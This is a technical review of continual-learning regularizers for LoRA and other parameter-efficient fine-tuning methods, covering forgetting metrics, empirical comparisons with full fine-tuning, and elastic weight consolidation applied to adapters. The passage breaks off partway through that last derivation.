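# Continual Learning Regularizers for Adapters and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning

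## What adapters change and how the classic remedies for forgetting work

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on new data. It is the usual way to teach a general large language model the vocabulary of a trade or the format of a company's documents. Many people now leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Either way, the training can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Continual learning researchers have worked on remedies since the 1990s. Many of these are regularizers, extra terms in the training objective that penalise departures from the old network. Researchers designed them mostly for training that changes every weight, so it is an open question how well they work with adapters.

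Staff at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and researchers at São Paulo State University trained adapters on about 17,000 private well drilling reports so that two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, could answer questions about drilling in Portuguese. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) warned that training on raw reports might erode the models' ability to follow instructions, because the reports differ a great deal from the conversations that taught the models to do so. With the report-trained adapter at full strength, Qwen scored 68.8% for similarity to reference answers, compared with 71.9% at a fraction of that strength. The same reduction raised Llama's score from 63.2% to 68.5%. Similarity to reference answers is an indirect measure of instruction following, but the results suggest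 that the full-strength adapter did some harm as well as good.

Training an adapter on harmless data can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained an ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions. Afterwards, the model refused only 62 to 67% of the harmful prompts in three safety test sets. In another of their experiments, the same model complied with about 7% of such prompts before fine-tuning.

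Forgetting does not always happen. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B's general capabilities stayed close to those of the untouched model after it was trained to label financial text. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which describes a model trained on Panasonic's technical documents, reports that the training method alone does not predict how much a model will forget.

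### From full fine-tuning to adapters

Full fine-tuning continues training from the model's existing weights. Each step computes how the error on some new examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the error is the negative log probability of each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). This error does not include old tasks. Full fine-tuning also needs a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

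LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is now the standard alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a weight matrix needs for a new task has low rank, which means that a few directions account for all of it. They froze the trained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and added the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and h is the vector that leaves it. A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to d numbers. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and folding α/r into B lets us write the LoRA update as ΔW = BA. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The base model here is the model before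 the adapter is added, usually already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 65,536 in each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many.

After training, a user can compute W₀ + BA once and store the sum, so that the adapted model runs no slower than the original. Subtracting BA recovers W₀, which makes forgetting reversible, whereas reversing full fine-tuning requires a complete copy of the old weights. However, removing the adapter also removes the new skill. Guerra and colleagues instead scaled the adapter's update, using W₀ + sΔW with s from 0.1 to 1. Easy removal also suits organisations with restricted documents. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate adapter for each group of documents, each with less than 0.1% of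 the base model's parameters, and attached only those that a user had permission to see.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) applies LoRA to a compressed base model. It stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows 16 possible values, spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have. It also keeps one scaling constant for every block of 64 weights. Whenever a layer needs its weights, the software expands them to 16 bits and multiplies as usual. Gradients flow back through the expanded weights, but training updates only the LoRA matrices, which stay in 16 bits. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model this way takes less than 48 GB of memory, compared with more than 780 GB for full fine-tuning. However, the base model is now a rounded copy of the one the user wanted to preserve, which has its own drawbacks.

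Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer computes a key and a value vector for every token, and later tokens use these vectors through attention. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed a few extra positions before the text (ten, by default) and learned keys and values for them that correspond to no real words. About 250,000 learned numbers were enough for a task that turned tables into sentences. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training. Unlike a merged LoRA update, a prefix takes up room in the model's context and adds some computation to every request.

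### The classic remedies

Training fewer parameters reduces forgetting somewhat. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning, but that the remaining losses are serious. This is a case for borrowing from continual learning, where forgetting was a problem long before language models.

Forgetting was worse than early researchers expected. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But in experiments published in 1989 and 1990, simple networks trained on one dataset and then another drastically forgot the first. A network can learn both when training alternates between them, so the forgetting isn't due to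 a lack of capacity. Training on a new task therefore has to preserve the old solution without restricting the network so much that it cannot learn. Researchers call keeping old behaviour stability and learning new tasks plasticity. An average score hides the trade-off between them, because a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one.

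**Elastic weight consolidation.** EWC holds on to the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network that already knew task A on a new task B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the ordinary error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the importance of weight i, comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output distribution responds to a small change in its parameters. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, more strongly where the old task depends on that weight more.

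Penalizing changes to some weights more than others helps a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each new task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first.

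The method stores two numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, and needs no old data once it has the importances. It assumes that the network has spare parameters, so that some good solution to the new task lies close to the old one. It also assumes that importance can be measured separately for each weight, as if weights did not interact. Van de Ven and colleagues consider importance very hard to estimate well because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complicated. Computing F also requires examples of the old behaviour, and people who download a trained model rarely have its training data.

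**Replay**, the second remedy, mixes old examples into the new training data and adds their error to the total loss. CLEAR, the method in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), trains an agent on new experience for plasticity and on replayed experience for stability. Replay requires storing either inputs with their correct answers or a second model that can generate them. The network needs little beyond enough capacity for old and new tasks together, but replay assumes that the stored examples represent what the user wants the network to retain.

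Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of replay data must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. That objection has weakened somewhat, because a small amount of replay can be enough. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that learning something is usually harder than preventing its loss. Replay also works outside the laboratory. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a coding model whose general reasoning degraded when it was trained on a company's internal data. The team responded by mixing in some of the parent model's original training data. However, the team wasn't training an adapter, and it had the original data, which most adapter users lack.

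**Distillation from the old model.** The third remedy gets by without old data. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, took an image classifier, ran the new task's images through it before training, and recorded the probabilities it gave for the old labels. They then trained the network to predict the new labels correctly while still producing roughly the recorded probabilities for the old ones. The loss for the old task was

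L_old = −Σᵢ yᵢ′ log ŷᵢ′

where y holds the recorded probabilities and ŷ the current ones. The primes mark a softening step, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 2, their choice, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The less likely labels thus count for more, and they carry information about which classes the old network treated as similar. In practice the exact measure of similarity made little difference.

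The method stores either the old network's outputs on new inputs or a copy of the old network to compute them. Its assumptions hold less well for language models. Li and Hoiem's network had shared layers and a separate output layer for each task, so the old outputs and the new labels never competed directly. A language model has one output, the probability of the next token, and both losses act on it. If the old model gives the company's preferred phrasing a probability of 2% and fitting the new data requires 90%, no setting of the weights can match both.

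The method also assumes that new inputs elicit the old behaviour. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new images may be a poor sample of the old task, though preserving outputs on them still worked well in their experiments. The mismatch is clearly larger when the new inputs are drilling reports and the old behaviour is refusing harmful requests. A report on a stuck drill bit contains no harmful request, so matching the old model's predictions on it does little to directly constrain how the model answers one.

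### Parameter, activation and output space

These remedies differ in what they hold fixed, which matters a good deal for adapters. Parameter-space constraints act on the weights. EWC is the standard example, and a plain penalty on the size of ΔW is another.

A constraint in activation space acts on the internal vectors that the network computes from an input. Asif and Amiri provide an example. They identified a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors that are associated with refusing, and penalised the part of any change that lay along those directions:

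‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h is the original vector, h̃ the edited one, and P the projection that keeps only the refusal directions. Changes in all other directions add nothing to the penalty. The adapter here edits internal vectors directly instead of using LoRA, but the principle does not depend on that.

A constraint in output space acts on the predicted probabilities, as in Learning without Forgetting. For language models the usual measure is the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities p₀ and the adapted model's p:

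KL(p₀‖p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Constraints on activations and outputs need inputs on which to compare the old and new models. Van de Ven and colleagues call these inputs anchor points. Replay is closely related, and it is the same as distillation when the targets for the replayed examples are the old model's predictions.

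An adapter separates these spaces in a way that full fine-tuning does not. Freezing the weights does not by itself preserve knowledge, because the layer's output is W₀x + BAx and freezing W₀ fixes only the first term. *CURLoRA* (Fawi, 2024), which writes A and B the other way round, shows algebraically that the output shifts by exactly the input multiplied by the low-rank update, whatever W₀ contains. The next layer then receives a different input, so even layers without an adapter produce different outputs.

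The size of the update also doesn't determine how much behaviour will change. In the simplest case, rank 1, ΔW = baᵀ for two vectors a and b, and the output shifts by b(a·x). The update doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to a, while an input that points along a gets the full shift. The update is the same size in both cases, so a penalty on that size cannot distinguish an adapter that preserves refusals from one that disrupts them. EWC's importance weights are meant to add the missing information about inputs, but their quality is limited by the examples used to estimate them.

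Fawi's own experiment shows, in an extreme case, that freezing the original weights does not by itself protect a model's behaviour. He trained LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on three classification tasks in a row, with 1,000 examples for each. He then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step. It rose from 5.44 to more than 17,000 at every rank he tried, although the original weights had not changed. The tests were small, and he had replaced the layer that predicts words with a separate classifier for each task, so training probably put no pressure on the model to keep producing sensible text. A collapse of that size is therefore unlikely in ordinary use.

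Prefix tuning changes none of the base model's weights. Every θᵢ − θᵢ* in EWC's formula therefore stays at zero for those weights, and the penalty on them has no effect. Yet the prefix still affects every activation to its right, as Li and Liang observe.

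## Measuring what a plain adapter forgets

Before choosing a regularizer, it makes sense to train the adapter without one and measure how much the model forgets. The forgetting may be small enough to ignore, as it was for the Qwen3-8B model trained to label financial text. If it isn't, the score from this run is the baseline that any remedy should improve on.

### Four scores from one table

R(t,i) is the score on task i after training on task t, and R(0,i) is the base model's score on task i before the adapter is trained. The percentages below are invented and describe one adapter trained on three tasks in a row. The last column tracks a behaviour that the base model had already learned and that none of the three tasks teaches.

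| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| After task 1 | 80 | 32 | 50 | 76 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 75 | 48 | 70 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 69 | 85 | 64 |

With T tasks in total, the usual scores are:

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | (1/T) Σᵢ R(T,i) | (60 + 69 + 85)/3 = 71.3 |
| Plasticity | (1/T) Σᵢ R(i,i) | (80 + 75 + 85)/3 = 80 |
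| Backward transfer | (1/(T−1)) Σᵢ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i < T | (−20 − 6)/2 = −13 |
| Retained accuracy | R(T,i)/R(0,i) | 64/80 = 80% |

Plasticity is the average of the tasks' scores, each measured just after training on that task. Backward transfer compares those scores with the final ones, so a negative value means forgetting and a positive value means later tasks helped earlier ones. Retained accuracy, as written, applies to abilities the base model already had. For a newly learned task, the divisor is R(i,i), which gives 60/80, or 75%, for task 1. Only retained accuracy reflects the 16-point drop in instruction following, because the other three scores are computed from the new tasks alone.

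Some researchers divide backward transfer by T instead of T − 1, which gives −8.7 here. The difference matters when comparing papers. If T is used, the final average equals plasticity plus backward transfer (80 − 8.7 = 71.3), so a reader can work out plasticity for papers that leave it out.

### The TRACE benchmark

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains eight tasks for testing models that already follow instructions. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) lists two orders for training on these tasks. In one, the model first learns to judge the stance of Chinese social media posts, then to classify US central bank statements as hawkish or dovish. It goes on to summarise city council meetings, predict the next line of a Python program, answer school science questions, solve two kinds of arithmetic problem and simplify German news articles.

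Each task has 5,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 test examples per task, whereas *SAE-FD* (2026) describes test sets of 500. The scoring rules differ between tasks. The stance, central bank and arithmetic tasks require an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that gives the right answer inside a full sentence scores zero. Some of the forgetting that TRACE measures may therefore be a change in answer format.

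TRACE also measures what happens to the base model's abilities. For a set of M tests that the training tasks don't cover, it computes the average change from the base model:

Δ = (1/M) Σᵢ [R(t,i) − R(0,i)]

Wang and colleagues computed this separately for general ability, instruction following and safety. The general tests cover factual knowledge, reasoning, several languages, common sense and reading. Instruction following uses 475 prompts from two collections. The safety set has only 178 prompts, all about hateful speech, so it is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses other harmful requests.

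Wang and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on the task sequence in four of five models, all except Baichuan2-7B. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, full fine-tuning finished with an average of 48.7 and backward transfer of −8.3, while LoRA finished at 12.7 with backward transfer of −45.7. Because they divide backward transfer by T, subtracting it from the final average gives plasticity, which was 57.0 for full fine-tuning and 58.4 for LoRA. The two methods therefore learned the tasks about equally well, but LoRA then lost most of what it had learned.

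The result was reversed for general abilities, which full fine-tuning damaged more than LoRA did. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 28.8% to 2% after training on the sequence. A plausible reason for the split is that all eight tasks share one small set of LoRA weights, so each task overwrites the last, while the frozen weights preserve much of the base model's ability. Training a separate adapter for each task avoids the overwriting, provided the user knows which task each request belongs to. For someone who adapts a model only once, the changes from the base model matter most, because there is no earlier adapter task to forget.

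### Comparing runs that have learned the same amount

Suppose a second adapter, trained at a much lower learning rate, scores only 50, 40 and 60 on the three invented tasks right after training on each, and 49, 40 and 60 after training on all three. Its backward transfer is −0.5, against −13 for the first adapter. It looks far more stable, but its plasticity is 50 instead of 80, and it improved on the base model by only 10 points per task. An untrained adapter would also show zero forgetting, because it has learned nothing to forget.

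Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, dealt with this by comparing methods at equal progress on the new task. They recorded forgetting when each run first reached a given level of new-task performance, however many steps that took. Anyone training an adapter can do the same by scoring saved checkpoints on the new task and on the old abilities, plotting one score against the other, and comparing the curves at the new-task score the application needs. If the application needs 75%, a method that never gets past 60% has failed, even if it forgets very little.

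The comparison should also include several learning rates per method, because one rate may reach the same new-task score as another with less forgetting.

### Does LoRA protect the model by itself?

The best-known early evidence comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers. In each case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

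After training on 20 billion tokens of raw Python, rank-256 LoRA averaged 0.617 on tests of the model's old abilities, and full fine-tuning averaged 0.545. But LoRA had also learned less, solving 22.4% of the programming problems against 26.3%. The question-and-answer runs on code allow a fairer comparison, because rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning there, with 49.8% against 49.7%, and still forgot less. On mathematics, rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and with question-and-answer data full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues started from a model without instruction tuning, so their experiments don't measure the loss of instruction following or refusals.

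They had also tuned each method's learning rate only for performance on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their pattern with the same tuning, then shows that it changes with the learning rate. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and some full fine-tuning checkpoint always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The published curves are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and both methods used the same optimizer as pretraining, which someone adapting a downloaded model may not be able to do.

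*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and retained 41.2% of the model's accuracy on everyday objects, while LoRA reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. Lowering the learning rate did not close the gap, since full fine-tuning retained between 3.7% and 55.0% across four learning rates.

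The largest reported advantage for LoRA is the least convincing. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) trained BERT-base, a small language encoder, on four classification tasks in a row. Over five paired runs, forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. But full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

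The contradiction is explained by plasticity, the average accuracy on each task right after training on it. Pandey averaged forgetting over the three earlier tasks, so forgetting lowers the four-task average accuracy by three quarters of that figure. Adding this amount back gives a plasticity of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% across the four validation sets, so the LoRA adapters had probably learned very little and had little to forget.

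The learning rate is a likely cause, because Pandey used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. When *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tuned the rates separately on another encoder task, LoRA's best rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. Pandey's longer sequence of six tasks also supports this explanation. Average forgetting stayed low at 5.6%, but accuracy fell by 36 to 37 points on the task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. About 68% of that task's validation pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose about 37 points.

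Pandey also tried to find out which feature of LoRA prevents forgetting by freezing different parts of BERT:

| What training could change | Share of weights frozen | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two layers | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Top layer | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| Top layer except its attention | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Final classifier only | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA on all layers | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the classifier limited forgetting nearly as well as LoRA. Pandey takes this as a sign that freezing weights is what limits forgetting and that low rank adds little. That may be right, but Pandey reports forgetting without new-task accuracy for this ablation, so the configurations that forgot least may have done so only because they learned least.

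Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, matched the two methods on learning and found almost no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions it had answered incorrectly, then counted how many of these it learned to answer and how many previously correct answers became wrong. The LoRA adapters had rank 16 and covered the attention layers.

| Question set | Learned, full / LoRA | Forgotten, full / LoRA |
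|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 24.8% / 24.8% | 21.4% / 20.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 27.1% / 27.4% | 46.5% / 50.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.1% / 32.1% | 9.3% / 8.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.6% / 31.6% | 19.8% / 19.9% |

LoRA forgot slightly more on MedQA, slightly less on two of the other sets, and the same on the last. This is good evidence that low rank alone doesn't guarantee protection, but Yang and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it. When they switched full fine-tuning to Adam, the model learned all 704 MedQA questions it had got wrong and forgot 31.9% of the rest. With plain gradient descent, it had learned 191 and forgotten 46.5%. The optimizer mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and they did not report LoRA with Adam.

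LoRA therefore seems to protect against forgetting in some settings, such as code and CLIP, but not in others. This protection is too unreliable to assume, particularly for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, which none of these matched comparisons tested.

### Intruder dimensions and adapter size

One explanation for LoRA's forgetting starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

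W = Σⱼ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction vⱼ and produces output along uⱼ, scaled by the singular value σⱼ. The pieces with the largest singular values contribute most to the layer's output.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing dominant directions. LoRA added new ones, which they named intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every singular vector xᵢ of the original matrix is below a threshold ε:

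maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

A vector can be unlike all the original directions even though those directions span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly across the original directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. They found intruders in versions of LLaMA2-7B trained with LoRA at ranks up to 256, and almost none after full fine-tuning. Intruders grew stronger as training went on, and more training data produced more of them, up to a point.

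To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. Multiplying an intruder's singular value by a factor c between 0 and 1 changes the matrix to

W′ = W − (1 − c)σuvᵀ

This greatly improved the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data and barely reduced its performance on the new task. Weakening other singular vectors did not have the same effect. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests a repair that needs no further training. The repair is also more selective than scaling down the whole adapter, as the Petrobras team did with its drilling models. The tests measured only prediction of general text, so they don't show whether the repair would restore refusals or instruction following.

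Intruder dimensions may also explain LoRA's poor results on TRACE. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on several tasks in sequence, these dimensions accumulated and LoRA tended to forget earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did.

Forgetting may also depend on how large the update grows, whatever its direction. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, tracked a LoRA adapter for the encoder RoBERTa during training. The adapter's largest singular value rose as the model's accuracy on pretraining text fell. Both changes would happen with more training anyway, so the trend doesn't establish that the update's size causes the forgetting.

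Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, derived an exact relation between adapter size and forgetting, though only for a linear classifier. They assumed that new inputs lie nearly at right angles to old ones and to each other, and they penalised the size of A and B during training. They defined forgetting as a loss of normalized margin, meaning the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's, divided by the overall size of the weights. Let ρ be the size of the pretrained weights and Θ the size of the adapter. When the directions are exactly at right angles and old and new data have the same classes, the results are

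share of old margin kept = ρ/√(ρ² + Θ²)

share of best new margin reached = Θ/√(ρ² + Θ²)

An adapter with half the norm of the pretrained weights keeps 89% of the old margin and reaches 45% of the best possible new margin. When the norms are equal, both figures are 71%. A stronger penalty on A and B shrinks Θ, so it moves the model along this trade-off without improving the trade-off itself.

However, most users don't worry about this kind of forgetting. When old and new inputs are at exact right angles, the adapter has no effect on old inputs, so every old prediction stays the same. The old margin shrinks only because it is divided by the total size of the weights, which has grown. The theory therefore shows how LoRA could learn without forgetting when old and new inputs have nothing in common. It doesn't cover the harder case, where a company's documents and ordinary user requests share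 vocabulary, grammar and many internal features.

Marchetta and colleagues allowed for that overlap when they worked out the learning dynamics of a two-layer network that learns one task in full and then a second through LoRA. Forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar, because very different tasks barely interacted and very similar ones could share what the network had already learned. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning only while the network's units had not yet specialised in the first task. Once they had, LoRA reused those units and forgot just as much. Limiting an update's rank does not keep it away from directions the old task uses. The model is far simpler than a transformer, although LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning in an 18-layer image network.

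### The dispute over rank

Biderman and colleagues found that raising the rank improved learning but increased forgetting, as expected if low rank protects a model. Marchetta and colleagues found a reason to avoid excess rank. In their model, learning stopped improving once the rank matched the number of features in the new task, while forgetting kept growing. Results at very high ranks complicate this pattern. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, intruder dimensions disappeared at rank 2,048, where LoRA's update came to resemble that of full fine-tuning.

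Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank hardly matters when tasks are different enough. Steele took the directions in which each task's training pushes the weights and measured θ, the smallest angle between the two tasks' sets of directions. The proposed law for forgetting F is

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

where α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant). The bracket is zero when the tasks share a direction and one when they are at right angles. On synthetic tasks the fitted α was 1.93, so forgetting rose as the tasks moved apart.

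Most researchers expect the opposite. Methods that force each new update to be orthogonal to earlier ones assume that separation prevents interference. In Steele's own derivation, the leading interference term also vanishes at right angles, and the positive sign comes from the fit. Steele attributes the sign to the more distinct tasks in these experiments also being harder to retain, in which case the law describes those tasks more than LoRA itself.

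Support from real data is weak. Across pairs of image classification tasks, forgetting and the separation term had a correlation of −0.507, whereas the law predicts a positive one. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation of 0.525 when analysing layers separately. With only eight to ten task pairs, neither figure is precise.

The claim about rank is based on three ranks, with three to five runs of each. On the image tasks, average forgetting was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16. On the language tasks, it was 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8%. Forgetting was lowest at rank 4 in both cases, so these results fit a modest effect of rank at least as well as they fit no effect. Biderman's larger experiments deserve more weight, though part of the effect in them comes from higher-rank adapters learning more.

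### What to settle before adding a regularizer

A regularizer can look effective only because the adapter it is compared with had bad settings. Learning rate deserves the most attention. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, LoRA's accuracy was 3.4 points lower at the rate chosen in advance than at the best rate, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 points lower. The scaling constant α interacts with the learning rate because both affect the size of the update. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that some combinations of the two made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same new-task accuracy.

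Choosing the learning rate by new-task score alone can therefore lead to more forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six adapter methods with learning rates chosen that way. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But in the small-adapter setting for Qwen, LoRA's selected rate was unusually high, and LoRA then forgot the most of the six methods. It is better to set a minimum new-task score, try at least three or four rates, and choose the run with the least forgetting among those that meet the minimum.

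The number of training steps needs the same treatment. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting generally worsened with longer training, even after the model had stopped improving on the new task. On mathematics questions, rank-256 LoRA reached its best score after eight passes through the data, and its average score on old abilities was even lower after sixteen. Saving checkpoints makes it possible to stop at the first one that is good enough.

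The sensible rank is the smallest that reaches the required score, and it varies by task. In Biderman's question-and-answer runs, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics, while code needed rank 256. Each rank needs its own search over learning rates, because otherwise a difference in scores between ranks may only mean that one adapter was undertrained.

There is less evidence about which layers to adapt. The original LoRA experiments adapted only two of the attention matrices, whereas Biderman and colleagues adapted every attention and feedforward matrix, which they describe as best practice. Yang and colleagues adapted attention alone, which may be one reason their results differ. Pandey measured 2.9% forgetting with LoRA on only BERT's top layer and 2.6% with LoRA on all layers. Those adapters may have learned too little for the comparison to mean much, but it gives no reason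 to expect that adapting fewer layers will reduce forgetting.

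## Penalising weight changes: elastic weight consolidation with LoRA

If an adapter with good settings still forgets too much, the most established remedy is a penalty on weight changes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by that weight's importance. This approximates a penalty on changes in the model's outputs, which helps to show how to apply EWC to an adapter. Penalising the LoRA matrices A and B separately is the most obvious method, but not the best.

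### An output constraint written in weights

Suppose a user wants the adapted model to keep making the base model's predictions on a set of old inputs. Let θ* be the base model's weights and δ a change to them. The average KL divergence over the old inputs x is

D(δ) = Eₓ KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ*₊δ(·|x))

For small δ, a Taylor expansion splits this into terms of increasing order. The constant term is zero, because the base model agrees with itself. The first-order term is zero too. Probabilities must sum to one, so the gradients of log p, averaged over the model's own predictions, cancel out. That leaves the second-order term:

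D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Eₓ E_y[ggᵀ] and g = ∇ log p_θ*(y|x)

Here y is an output drawn from the base model's own predictions, and F is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries Fᵢ, which gives ½ Σᵢ Fᵢδᵢ², the penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues with λ = 1.

EWC is therefore an approximate output constraint. Unlike with a direct constraint, the user can compute F once and then train without the old inputs or the base model's predictions on them. However, the approximation holds only for small weight changes.

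*Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Chen and Garner, 2024) derives the same penalty using Bayesian inference. It treats the old data as evidence about the weights and approximates the resulting distribution with a Gaussian centred on the old weights (a Laplace approximation). This derivation assumes that the old training ended at an optimum. The KL derivation doesn't need this assumption, which is helpful for chat models because they are trained in several stages with different objectives, and their final weights are probably not optimal for any one of them.

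The full Fisher matrix of a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so EWC uses only the diagonal. The diagonal ignores how changes to different weights combine. For example, take a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the input to protect is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the weights shifts the output by 2, a squared change of 4. Adding (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged because the two changes cancel. Both weights have an importance of 1, so the diagonal penalty is 2 in both cases, when the squared changes are 4 and 0.

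The diagonal penalty adds up a separate term for each weight, but LoRA changes many weights together, so it often penalises changes whose effects cancel out. For example, a rank-1 update ΔW = baᵀ doesn't change the layer's output for a protected input x orthogonal to a. If every output counts equally, the diagonal penalty for this update is still ‖b‖² Σⱼ aⱼ²xⱼ².

### Why separate penalties on A and B go wrong

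An adapter's trainable parameters are the entries of A and B, so standard EWC code would estimate an importance for each entry and penalise its movement. But the model's behaviour depends only on the product BA, and many pairs of factors give the same product. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

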